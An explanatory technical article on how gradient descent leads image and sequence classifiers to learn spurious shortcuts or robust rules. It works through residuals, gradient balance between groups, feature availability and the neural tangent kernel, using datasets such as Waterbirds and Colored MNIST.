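# How gradient descent learns a robust rule or a shortcut from biased training data

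## Background: two features that predict the same label

Training adjusts a neural network classifier's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the labels on a set of examples. The labels alone do not determine which property of the input the network uses. If two properties both predict the label, a network can score well in training by relying on either one. We can tell which one it uses only from inputs where the two properties predict different labels.

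In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, an image dataset with this structure, by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The label is the kind of bird, either waterbird (gulls, pelicans, mallards) or landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have a lake or an ocean behind them, and 95% of the landbirds have a forest. The bird itself always indicates the right label, and the background does so in 95% of the training images.

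The background is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label on most or all training examples but not under test conditions. The *robust rule*, which here depends on the bird, is the feature or computation that gives the correct label in both training and testing. Papers also call it the core, stable, invariant or signal feature. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects cases from across machine learning, including classifiers that recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach, and a pneumonia detector that learned to tell hospitals apart by marks on their X-ray scans.

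Whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on the test data. A bird classifier tested only on birds in their usual habitat would lose little accuracy by using the background. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) shows this in a model with two inputs, one robust and one a shortcut. The same trained classifier can be harmless on one test population and worse than chance on another, depending on how the shortcut relates to the label in each.

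A training example is *shortcut-consistent* if the shortcut gives the correct label and a *counterexample* if it gives the wrong one. The *shortcut share* r is the fraction of training examples that are shortcut-consistent. According to the group counts in *Mind the GAP* (2024), 4,555 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds are shortcut-consistent, so r = 0.95. The 240 counterexamples are 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. When the two labels are equally common, r = 0.5 means the shortcut carries no information about the label. Some papers instead give a correlation ρ = 2r − 1, so r = 0.95 corresponds to ρ = 0.9.

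### CelebA and Colored MNIST

CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, has an unintended bias. The label is whether the person's hair is blond, and the shortcut is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training faces are blond men, against 22,880 blond women. But r doesn't summarize this dataset well, because the rule "women are blond, men are not" fits only 55% of the training faces, as most of the women are not blond. The bias is among the blond faces, 94% of which are women. Waterbirds is a clearer example for arguments that depend on the value of r.

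Colored MNIST allows tighter control because researchers add the colour themselves to MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) gives digits 0 to 4 one label and digits 5 to 9 the other, then flips a quarter of the labels at random. It colours each image red or green to match the resulting label, but gives the wrong colour to 20% of the images in one part of the training data and 10% in the other. The test data reverses this pattern by giving 90% of images the wrong colour. A network with standard training scored 87.4% on the training data and 17.1% on the test data.

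Because of the flipped labels, digit shape predicts the label correctly only 75% of the time, while colour does so 80% to 90% of the time. Colour is therefore the better predictor, and a network that relies on it is not making a mistake by the standard of its training data. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the robust rule has no exceptions.

Other versions remove the noise. In one from *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), the label is the true digit class, and colour agrees with it 90% and 80% of the time in training and 10% at test. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) uses all ten digits as labels and varies r. Its standard network classified 75% of counterexamples correctly at r = 0.95 and 28% at r = 0.995. All these versions are called Colored MNIST, so it helps to check which one a result comes from.

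We should not expect a result on one dataset to carry over to another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared 22 training methods and found only a mild correlation between their scores on Waterbirds and CelebA. In the paper's account, a dataset's difficulty depends on three things: how strongly the shortcut correlates with the label, how easily the model picks up the shortcut, and how easily it picks up the intended feature.

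### Gradient descent, margins and residuals

In a task with two labels, +1 and −1, the network computes a single number f(x) for each input x. The sign of f(x) is the prediction, and its absolute value is the confidence. The *margin* m = y·f(x) is f(x) multiplied by the true label y. A correct prediction has a positive margin, which is larger when the network is more confident.

Training needs a quantity to make small. A common choice for two labels is the logistic loss,

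$$\ell(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m}),$$

which is large for confident errors and falls towards zero as the margin grows. Gradient descent lowers the average of this loss over the training examples. At each step it computes the gradient, which records how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter, and then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. In practice each step uses a random batch of examples, and training takes many thousands of steps.

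How much does one example contribute to a step? The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is

$$\frac{d\ell}{dm} = -\frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}.$$

The fraction on the right, without its minus sign, is the *residual*, written q below. The parameters θ affect the loss only through the margin, so the chain rule gives

$$-\nabla_\theta\, \ell = q\,\nabla_\theta\, m.$$

Here ∇m is the direction in parameter space that raises this example's margin fastest. Each example therefore pushes the network towards a larger margin on that same example, and the residual sets the strength of the push. A step of size η over N examples adds the pushes together:

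$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i q_i\,\nabla_\theta\, m_i.$$

| Margin | Prediction | Loss | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | wrong, fairly confident | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | undecided | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | right, fairly confident | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | right, very confident | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The residual is also the probability that the network assigns to the wrong label. If their margin directions have equal length, an example at margin −2 pushes about 130 times as hard as one at margin 5. The residual never reaches zero, though, and a great many tiny pushes in the same direction can still add up. When a whole group of examples has margins so large that its gradients are close to zero, the group is in *saturation*. (With more than two classes the usual loss is cross-entropy, and the probability assigned to all the wrong classes together plays a similar part.)

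### Measuring which feature a network uses

Average accuracy barely reflects the problem. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds and measured 97.3% average test accuracy, weighting each group by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that set, so misclassifying all of them would lower the average by only about one percentage point. Researchers therefore usually report *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among all combinations of label and shortcut value. The same network's worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. On CelebA, average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%.

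One can also build a test set with the shortcut reversed, made up entirely of counterexamples. For a task with two equally common labels, this is what three pure strategies would score:

| Strategy | Shortcut-consistent examples | Half and half | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shortcut | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |

On the half-and-half set, a model that uses the shortcut scores the same as one that guesses. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a network that learned to tell stars from moons in images where each shape always appeared in the same two corners. When the shapes moved, its accuracy fell to chance. This drop is evidence that the network relied on location, but only because the network had done well before the shapes moved.

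Counterexamples, where the shortcut points to the wrong label, show which feature a network relies on. Random guessing would be right half the time, so a network that is wrong on nearly all of them must have information about the label, and here that information comes from the shortcut. In Li's two-input model, if the robust input has weight a and the shortcut has weight b, the margin is a + b on shortcut-consistent examples and a − b on counterexamples. If both weights are positive and b exceeds a, the model gets every counterexample wrong.

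Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found this pattern in small transformers, the type of network behind language models. The networks had to classify the sum of five integers as odd or even, and the shortcut was whether the largest integer was odd or even. One-layer networks trained at r = 0.7 or above averaged 90% to 100% accuracy on shortcut-consistent sequences but only 1% to 20% on counterexamples, which shows that they had learned the shortcut instead of the rule.

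Results on the photograph datasets need more careful interpretation because their labels are not equally common. Only 23% of Waterbirds training images show waterbirds, and only 15% of CelebA faces are blond. A network that favors the more common label when uncertain will do badly on waterbirds over land, regardless of how it uses the background. Comparing its accuracy on these images with its accuracy on waterbirds over water separates this effect from that of the background. Random guessing gives 10% accuracy in ten-class Colored MNIST, compared with 50% in two-class tasks.

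All these scores measure the network's output, whereas *decodability* measures what its internal activations contain. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) froze a trained network and trained a linear classifier to recover a given feature from one layer's activations on a set of images. High accuracy means that the feature is easy to read from that layer. It should be compared with the accuracy for an untrained network, which can already be well above chance. In one of their datasets, each image showed a large letter made of small copies of another letter, and both letters could be decoded from a network with random parameters with over 60% accuracy, where chance was 4.3%. A network also may not use a feature that can be decoded from it. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022)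 found networks with 0% worst-group accuracy from which the robust feature could still be decoded.

### No exceptions, fresh exceptions, fixed exceptions

Arguments about shortcuts often wrongly apply a conclusion about one kind of training set to another. The right conclusion depends on whether the training set contains counterexamples to the shortcut and, if it does, whether training repeats the same ones.

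At r = 1 there are no counterexamples, as with the stars and moons. The shortcut and the robust rule both fit every training example, so any preference between them must come from the network and the way it trains. Kirichenko and colleagues also made a version of Waterbirds without counterexamples, on which worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, compared with 73.8% at r = 0.95 and 91.9% at r = 0.5. The leading explanation for such failures is gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes this as a quickly learned feature shrinking the gradient that other features would need.

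*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) instead generates new training data for each batch. The data are strings of +1s and −1s in which one set of positions determines the label and another determines the shortcut. Each new string is a counterexample with probability 1 − r. Because there is no fixed training set, memorizing individual strings hardly helps the network. Residuals on new counterexamples stay large until the network learns something that applies across them, which in this dataset is the robust rule.

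Most real datasets contain a fixed set of counterexamples, and training goes through it many times. Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds for 300 passes, so each of the 56 images of waterbirds on land was used 300 times. Their network reached 100% training accuracy on every group, but its worst-group test accuracy was the 60.0% given above. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) likewise describes training accuracy on the rare groups as often perfect and test accuracy on them as consistently poor. A network can reduce the residuals of its counterexamples by memorising them, which means fitting details of particular images that do not recur in new ones. It can still find the robust rule from a fixed set, as some of Chou and Hoang's networks did when trained on a fixed set of 16,384 sequences.

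Suppose a network has learned the shortcut and has margins of about 5 on the shortcut-consistent examples and −2 on the counterexamples. The residuals are then 0.007 and 0.881. These residuals alone don't determine which examples still move the network, or towards what, because at r = 0.95 there are 19 shortcut-consistent examples for every counterexample, and the two groups need not push in the same direction.

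## What each group of examples contributes to the gradient

Many papers describe shortcut learning in two stages. According to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025), a classifier first uses the shortcut to fit the larger group with confidence. The loss on those examples flattens, leaving little gradient to push the model toward the robust feature, and the model then overfits the counterexamples. Chou and Hoang make the stronger claim that the gradients of shortcut-consistent examples "vanish". If so, the network could then learn the rule only from the counterexamples.

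Some algebra shows that when a network relies on a shortcut with exceptions, the shortcut-consistent examples supply half of the signal for the rule.

### How confident the shortcut can become

Suppose a network has learned the shortcut and nothing of the robust rule. Its output always has the sign that the shortcut suggests and a fixed size g, so the margin is g on shortcut-consistent examples and −g on counterexamples. The average loss is

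$$L(g) = r\,\log(1+e^{-g}) + (1-r)\,\log(1+e^{g}).$$

A larger g lowers the first term and raises the second. The loss is smallest where the two effects are equal:

$$\frac{r}{1+e^{g}} = \frac{1-r}{1+e^{-g}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g^* = \log\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

Qiu and colleagues give this optimum as their Lemma 2. At r = 0.95 it is 2.94, and the network then assigns the shortcut's label a probability of 0.95, which matches how often the shortcut is right. Any further confidence would add more loss on the counterexamples than it removed on the other examples.

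The residuals are 1 − r on shortcut-consistent examples and r on counterexamples, or 0.05 and 0.95 here. One counterexample therefore contributes 19 times as much to the gradient as one shortcut-consistent example, but there are 19 times as many shortcut-consistent examples. In a training set of 1,000 images, the residuals of the 950 shortcut-consistent images add up to 47.5, and so do those of the 50 counterexamples. Averaged over the whole training set, each group contributes r(1 − r).

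| r | Best margin g* | Residual, shortcut-consistent | Residual, counterexamples | Contribution of each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

This is *gradient balance*, in which the groups' weighted pushes on the shortcut are nonzero, equal and opposite. The groups can still contribute unequally to the loss. At r = 0.95, the loss is 0.05 on a shortcut-consistent example and 3.0 on a counterexample, so the counterexamples account for three quarters of the average loss but only half of the total residual.

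In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) analyse a simplified model of a wide network. They prove that if the shortcut is strong enough, then for an initial period the expected loss is below log 2 (about 0.69, the loss when a network gives both classes equal probability) on shortcut-consistent examples and above it on counterexamples. Training at first increases the loss on counterexamples because the shortcut-consistent examples outweigh them in the gradient.

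### The pushes cancel on the shortcut and add on the rule

In the two-input model, the rule has weight a and the shortcut has weight b, so the margin is a + b on shortcut-consistent examples and a − b on counterexamples. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) uses a dataset of this form. Its robust input always equals the label, and its shortcut input has the label's sign with probability r, so the dataset has only four distinct points.

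Since every example pushes its own margin up, a shortcut-consistent example raises both a and b, while a counterexample raises a and lowers b. If the two residuals are q₊ and q₋, the total pushes are

$$\text{on } b:\;\; r\,q_+ - (1-r)\,q_-, \qquad\qquad \text{on } a:\;\; r\,q_+ + (1-r)\,q_-.$$

At the shortcut's best margin, both products equal r(1 − r), so the push on the shortcut is zero and the push on the rule is 2r(1 − r).

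The network still learns about birds from an image that it already classifies correctly because of the background. It assigns the right label a probability of only 95%, and the gradient from the remaining 5% error increases the weight of everything in the image that indicates that label, including the bird.

At the start of training every residual is 1/2, so the push on the rule is also 1/2. Dividing 2r(1 − r) by 1/2 gives a slowdown factor of 4r(1 − r), which is 0.36 at r = 0.9, 0.19 at r = 0.95 and about 0.04 at r = 0.99. Qiu and colleagues prove in their Lemma 3 that the gradient on the rule's weights is 4r(1 − r) times what it would be if the shortcut carried no information. Their proof is for a two-layer network trained on strings of +1s and −1s, and it assumes that one part of the network already gives the best shortcut-only output and that the rest still outputs roughly zero.

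The lemma gives only the total. The half-and-half split is an inference from the proof, where both groups' terms have the weight r(1 − r). The shortcut parts of these terms cancel, and the rule parts are equal and add up.

The same arithmetic explains the slowdown. Among 1,000 images at r = 0.95, the shortcut-consistent group's push on the rule falls from 475 to 47.5 as the network learns the shortcut. This is consistent with the usual account, in which the larger group loses most of its influence. The counterexamples' push rises from 25 to 47.5, which is too little to make up for the loss. Their residual began at 1/2 and cannot exceed 1, so their push can at most double, however small the other group's gradient becomes.

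LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, reach the same two combinations of residuals in a different setting. Their label depends on whether two input bits differ, and a third bit is the shortcut. In an idealised version with a single neuron, the shortcut on its own settles at the margin log(r/(1 − r)), and the rule then grows exponentially at the rate

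$$2r(1-r)\,\log\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

The extra logarithm appears because the rule's growth also depends on the neuron's output weight, which grew as the network learned the shortcut. The larger weight offsets part of the slowdown. As r rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the factor 2r(1 − r) falls about ninefold, but the rule's growth rate falls only 4.3-fold.

### How the split changes during training

The even split holds exactly when the shortcut's weight is at its best value. The table shows the two-input model in four states at r = 0.95. In the last state, the rule's weight is 5 and the shortcut's weight has adjusted accordingly.

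| State | Margins | Contribution, shortcut-consistent | Contribution, counterexamples | Push on shortcut | Push on rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0 and 0 | 0.475 | 0.025 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Shortcut only, at its best | 2.94 and −2.94 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.095 |
| Shortcut too strong | 5 and −2 | 0.006 | 0.044 | −0.038 | 0.050 |
| Rule learned | 6.49 and 3.51 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 | 0 | 0.003 |

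Margins of 5 and −2 correspond to a rule weight of 1.5 and a shortcut weight of 3.5. At these weights, the counterexamples supply about seven eighths of the signal for the rule, but they also reduce the shortcut's weight. If the rule's weight stayed at 1.5, the shortcut's would fall to 1.92, where the two groups would again contribute equally. In a real network, the counterexamples' share stays near one half if the shortcut adjusts much faster than the rule grows, and rises above one half if the rule grows quickly.

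The slowdown also eases as the network learns the rule. Qiu and colleagues compute the slowdown factor by fixing the rule's weight and finding the best shortcut weight for it. At r = 0.95, the factor rises from 0.19 when the rule's weight is zero to 0.33 when it is 1.5. For very large rule weights, the factor approaches 2√(r(1 − r)), or 0.44 here, which is the square root of its value at zero weight.

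The best shortcut weight falls over the same range, but only to half its original value, ½ log(r/(1 − r)). Qiu and colleagues write that it tends to zero, but that cannot be right for the logistic loss. When both margins are large, the loss is close to e^(−a)·[r·e^(−b) + (1 − r)·e^b], and the value of b that minimizes this does not depend on a.

### What the ratio of the two groups' gradients measures

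Researchers often compare the groups by averaging the gradient within each one. Call these mean gradients G₊ for shortcut-consistent examples and G₋ for counterexamples. A mean does not depend on the size of its group, but the gradient that moves the network does:

$$G = r\,G_+ + (1-r)\,G_-.$$

Wherever training stands still, G is zero. If the two means are not themselves zero, it follows that

$$G_+ = -\frac{1-r}{r}\,G_-, \qquad \frac{\lVert G_-\rVert}{\lVert G_+\rVert} = \frac{r}{1-r}, \qquad \cos(G_+, G_-) = -1.$$

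The weighted contributions, r·G₊ and (1 − r)·G₋, have the same length. The counterexamples' mean gradient, G₋, must therefore be nine times as long as the other group's, G₊, at r = 0.9 and 19 times as long at r = 0.95. This holds for any architecture and any loss that averages over examples.

At r = 0.9, a stalled network therefore produces a ratio of 9 while both groups are still contributing to the gradient, so this ratio is not evidence that the larger group has stopped contributing. Chou and Hoang measured a ratio of 8.84 and a cosine of −0.978 in one-layer transformers that kept using the shortcut at this value of r. The ratio also does not measure the size of the contributions. In the table above, it is 19 in both the second and last rows, although the contributions are over thirty times smaller in the last.

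How can training stand still when the push on the rule is 2r(1 − r)? That number multiplies a direction in parameter space, the one in which a small change would make the network rely more on the rule. For a rule that is hard to learn, hardly any small change has this effect, and the direction has almost no length. Write R for it and S for the corresponding direction of the shortcut. At the shortcut's best margin, the two groups' mean pushes are (1 − r)(R + S) and r(R − S). If R and S are at right angles, the ratio of lengths is r/(1 − r) whatever the length of R, and the cosine is

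$$\frac{\lVert R\rVert^2-\lVert S\rVert^2}{\lVert R\rVert^2+\lVert S\rVert^2}.$$

The cosine is 0 if the network can respond to the rule as easily as to the shortcut, and it approaches −1 as R shrinks. A value of −0.978 corresponds to an R about a tenth as long as S. In such a network, the shortcut-consistent examples still contribute to the gradient. Both groups have sizeable residuals, but their contributions nearly cancel.

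The identity holds under two conditions. First, weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at each step, must be negligible. Otherwise the parameters stop changing when the data's gradient offsets the decay, and G is not zero. This matters for Chou and Hoang's networks, which they trained with weight decay of 0.1 or 0.4. Second, the gradients must come from data distributed like the training groups. A network that has memorised its training counterexamples has small gradients on them but can have large gradients on new ones, so measuring on new data can give a ratio far above r/(1 − r).

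The identity also concerns the length of the mean gradient, not the mean of the individual gradient lengths. Li and colleagues measured the mean of the individual lengths on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or not, with toxic comments about Black people as the smaller group. In a standard classifier, the larger group's mean length quickly fell to nearly zero, while the smaller group's began high and decayed later. Gradient balance alone would produce a steep early drop in the larger group. At r = 0.95, the residual of shortcut-consistent examples falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and stays there, which looks close to zero on a plot. The smaller group's later decay is more informative, since its gradients would have stayed large under balance.

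### When the contributions do vanish

If the shortcut has no exceptions, nothing stops its margin from growing. As r approaches 1, log(r/(1 − r)) goes to infinity and r(1 − r) goes to zero. In the simplest case, where the shortcut's weight is the only parameter, the residual shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the training time. *Gradient Starvation* describes this situation.

Very rare counterexamples have nearly the same effect. LaBonte and Muthukumar's main theorem assumes that the share of counterexamples shrinks faster than 1/log d as the number of input bits d grows. The shortcut's margin then rises throughout the training run they analyse, and the rule's growth becomes exponentially small in that margin. By the end, accuracy tends to 100% on shortcut-consistent examples and to 0% on counterexamples. Each counterexample has a residual close to 1 throughout, but there are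 too few of them to contribute much to the gradient.

Contributions also vanish once the network has fitted every example, including the exceptions. If it fits them using the rule, both groups' margins become positive and their contributions shrink together, as in the last row of the table. In the four-point dataset of Nagarajan and colleagues, gradient descent run for an unlimited time approaches the max-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training points. For those four points, that boundary does not depend on the shortcut. The shortcut's weight stays finite while the rule's grows without limit, so the shortcut's share of the output goes to zero.

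Memorisation has a different effect on the shortcut. Suppose a network at r = 0.95 has memorised its counterexamples, with margins of 3. Their residual drops from 0.95 to 0.047, and their contribution from 0.0475 to 0.0024. The shortcut-consistent examples still contribute 0.0475, almost unopposed, so the shortcut's weight starts growing again. It can pass log(r/(1 − r)) as long as the memorised details keep the counterexamples correct. Eventually every residual is small, but the network still relies on the shortcut for new inputs. The usual account holds in this case, since the shortcut-consistent examples do stop contributing, but only after the network has found another way to fit the counterexamples. The late decay on CivilComments is consistent with either route, though standard training reached only 53.3% worst-group accuracy on that dataset, which suggests memorisation.

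### Square loss

Some theoretical work uses the square loss, ½(1 − m)², where m is the margin, instead of the logistic loss. The strength of an example's push is then 1 − m instead of the residual, so it starts at 1. The best shortcut-only output is 2r − 1. At r = 0.95, the margin is 0.9 for examples the shortcut gets right and −0.9 for those it gets wrong, so their pushes are 0.1 and 1.9. Weighted by group size, each group contributes 0.095, or 2r(1 − r) in general. The total push on the rule is 4r(1 − r), compared with 1 at the start, so the slowdown factor and the even split between groups are the same as with the logistic loss.

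The later stages differ under square loss. For a given rule weight a, the best shortcut weight is (2r − 1)(1 − a), which falls to zero as a approaches 1. The slowdown stays at 4r(1 − r) instead of easing. Square loss also has a target margin of 1. An example that reaches this margin contributes nothing to the gradient, and one that overshoots it pushes its own margin back down. A shortcut with no exceptions can therefore bring every gradient to zero at a finite weight, whereas under logistic loss some gradient always remains.

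*Gradient Starvation* also contrasts square loss with logistic loss. When a network behaves like a linear function of its parameters, training with square loss splits into independent processes along perpendicular directions, each with its own speed. Logistic loss generally doesn't allow this. In the two-input model with inputs of equal size, the directions are a + b and a − b, the margins of the two groups, rather than the rule and the shortcut themselves. The first margin closes its gap to the target at a rate proportional to r and the second at a rate proportional to 1 − r, so at r = 0.95 the counterexamples' margin closes its gap 19 times more slowly.

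## Why the shortcut is usually learned first

Networks trained on Colored MNIST learn the shortcut, colour, before the rule. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, trained a small image network on this dataset and found that colour almost alone determined the output up to the second pass through the data. In the two-input model at r = 0.95, however, the first gradient step pushes on the rule with a strength of 0.50 and on the shortcut with a strength of 0.45, so networks would learn the rule slightly sooner if nothing else mattered.

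The two-input model leaves out how large each feature is. Suppose the shortcut's input is ±3 while the rule's stays at ±1. The gradient on a weight is proportional to its input, so the shortcut's weight grows three times as fast as before, and each unit of that weight moves the output three times as far. Together, these effects make the shortcut's contribution to the output grow nine times as fast as before, at a rate of 4.05 compared with 0.50 for the rule.

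Yang and colleagues prove a version of this for a two-layer network with square loss, which behaves almost like a linear model early in training. If the rule and the shortcut appear in the input as vectors v_c and v_s, and the two labels are equally common, their contributions to the output at first grow in the ratio

$$\frac{\text{shortcut}}{\text{rule}} = (2r-1)\,\frac{\lVert v_s\rVert^2}{\lVert v_c\rVert^2}.$$

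At r = 0.95, the shortcut leads if its vector is more than about 5% longer than the rule's, but at r = 0.7 it has to be 58% longer.

A second theorem covers a slightly later time in training. Its bound depends on the noise-to-signal ratio of each feature, R_s for the shortcut and R_c for the rule. If counterexamples are a vanishing share of the data, the rule contributes at most about √2·R_s/R_c to the output on examples that fit the shortcut. When R_s is a tenth of R_c, this bound is about 0.14, compared with a target output of 1.

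### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) named these two influences *predictivity* and *availability* in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. Predictivity is how often a feature alone gives the correct label, which is r for a shortcut. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. Earlier studies had mostly varied predictivity, while this study varied both independently.

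Each of their synthetic examples starts from two numbers, one per feature, whose signs tend to match the label. Each number multiplies its own random direction in a 100-dimensional input, and an extra multiplier sets the feature's availability. The core feature had a predictivity of 0.9, so unlike the bird in Waterbirds, it sometimes failed to match the label. The shortcut's predictivity ranged from just above 0.5 to 0.9. Because the two features were correlated, even an ideal classifier would use the shortcut somewhat. The researchers therefore subtracted the ideal classifier's reliance on the shortcut from the network's and called the difference *shortcut bias*, which can be at most 1.

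When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the more available one. A large enough difference in availability made them rely more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive, and one such network had a bias of 0.53. When the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and a multiplier 64 times the core feature's, adding layers increased the bias. Linear networks showed little bias, but a single hidden layer with a standard nonlinear activation function was enough to produce a bias.

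The linear result is consistent with the ninefold difference in speed above because Hermann and colleagues measured networks after training. A linear network also learns the larger feature sooner, but it can then adjust its weights to undo the difference in scale, and the ideal classifier for these data is linear. For wide nonlinear networks, the paper derives a lasting bias towards the feature with the larger product of availability and separation between the classes. The derivation is better evidence for the direction of this bias than for its size, because it approximates the network and assumes little variation within each class, and the difference between the features first appears in a ninth derivative.

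The same pattern appeared in images. The researchers encoded the two features as the colours of a circle and a square, and a ResNet-18 relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when it was less predictive. On a version of Waterbirds where the bird's predictivity was 0.99, raising the background's predictivity lowered the network's accuracy on counterexamples far more than it would have lowered an ideal classifier's. Shrinking the background or removing its colour recovered some of that accuracy.

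### The first gradient step on parities

A multiplier is easy to control, but unlike a parity, it doesn't capture how complicated a feature is. The parity of k inputs, each +1 or −1, is their product. When the inputs are random, no smaller subset of them carries any information about the parity.

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) calculates the first gradient on such a task for one neuron that starts with equal weights on all n inputs and is active when most of them are +1. The gradient on the weight of input j depends on the average of y·x_j over the examples that activate the neuron. If j is one of the k relevant inputs, y·x_j is the product of the other k − 1 relevant inputs, because x_j² = 1. The gradient on a relevant input's weight therefore depends on how strongly a product of k − 1 inputs correlates with a majority vote of all n.

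That correlation is weak and shrinks fast as more inputs are multiplied together. With 101 inputs, a single input has a correlation of 0.080 with the majority, while a product of three has a correlation of magnitude about 0.0008. For an irrelevant input, the product that matters has k + 1 factors instead. Training uses the gap between the two cases to pick out the right inputs, and for small k this gap shrinks roughly as n^(−(k−1)/2).

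Qiu and colleagues add a shortcut in their Lemma 1. Let the shortcut be a parity of s inputs and the rule a parity of c other inputs, and let ξ_k be the majority's correlation with a product of k inputs. The initial gaps are, in size,

$$\text{shortcut: } \left(r-\tfrac12\right)\left|\xi_{s-1}-\xi_{s+1}\right|, \qquad \text{rule: } \tfrac12\left|\xi_{c-1}-\xi_{c+1}\right|.$$

The factors r − ½ and ½ are the initial pushes from the two-input model. The rest measures availability. Here is the case of a two-input shortcut and a four-input rule, with n = 101 and r = 0.9:

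| Feature | Factor from predictivity | Factor from availability | Initial push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, 2 inputs | 0.4 | 0.0804 | 0.032 |
| Rule, 4 inputs | 0.5 | 0.00083 | 0.00041 |

The gradient toward the shortcut is about 78 times as strong as the gradient toward the rule. A two-input shortcut that was right only 50.5% of the time would get a gradient as strong as the rule's. Training also uses random batches, and the number of examples needed to detect a signal in them grows with the inverse square of its strength, so the rule needs about 6,000 times as many as the shortcut.

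The power law is misleading unless k is small compared with n. Qiu and colleagues often used a four-input shortcut and a ten-input rule in strings of about 20 inputs. For 21 inputs and r = 0.9, the power law gives a ratio of 7,400, but the exact correlations give only 16. The lemma also covers only the first step of training, with every weight starting at +1 or −1. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem on the XOR task covers the shortcut's lead over a longer stretch of training.

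Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, tested how much of this early advantage lasts. Each feature was a parity hidden in its own block of bits, and a longer block made the feature less available. In one experiment, an eight-bit feature with a predictivity of 0.85 competed with a second feature of varying length and predictivity. With at least 80,000 training examples, both a plain feedforward network and a small Transformer ended up using the better predictor in every case.

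The outcome was different when five easy features, each right 60% of the time, competed with one perfect but harder feature. With 8,000 training examples, the feedforward network and the Transformer both fitted almost all the data, but they had trouble using the perfect feature once its block reached 10 bits, or 14 bits when the easy features had only two bits. Fresh examples in every batch helped the feedforward network, but the Transformer often did worse. This comparison is loose because the Transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings. A network that starts learning the harder feature late can therefore fail to learn it at all if data or training time runs out.

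### Learning order and the neural tangent kernel

Real images have no list of relevant bits to count. The *neural tangent kernel* offers a more general way to predict learning order. A gradient step on one example changes the network's output on other examples too, and the kernel measures by how much. For two inputs x and x′ it is

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

With square loss, a small gradient step on example x′ changes the output on x by ηK(x, x′)(y′ − f(x′)). If the network responds strongly to backgrounds, a step on one lake photograph shifts its output on all other lake photographs, whatever bird they show.

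In very wide networks the kernel hardly changes during training, so training with square loss again splits into independent processes. Each one fits a pattern across the training examples, called an eigenvector of the kernel (or an eigenfunction, for a continuous distribution of data). The error in a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−ηλt), so the network fits patterns with large eigenvalues first.

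In the two-input model with r = 0.95 and a shortcut three times as large as the rule, the eigenvalues are 9.83 and 0.17, so the network fits one pattern 56 times as fast as the other. When it has fitted only the fast pattern, the margins are 0.92 on shortcut-consistent examples and −0.75 on counterexamples. The slow pattern is almost zero on the shortcut-consistent examples and mainly corrects the network's output on the counterexamples.

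When the shortcut and robust inputs are the same size, fitting the fast pattern gives a margin of 1 on examples where the shortcut works and 0 on the counterexamples, so the model is undecided on the counterexamples rather than wrong. A high shortcut share is therefore not enough to make the model learn the shortcut first; the shortcut must also be more available than the robust rule.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, worked out the eigenfunctions for data that form clusters, as Waterbirds images do by background. Their model is a linear network, and each cluster k is a round cloud of points with share π_k and centre μ_k. If the centres are at right angles to one another and σ² is the average variance within clusters, the eigenvalue and the final weight of the feature pointing at centre k are

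$$\lambda_k = \sigma^2 + \pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2, \qquad |w_k| = \frac{\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\sigma^2+\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}.$$

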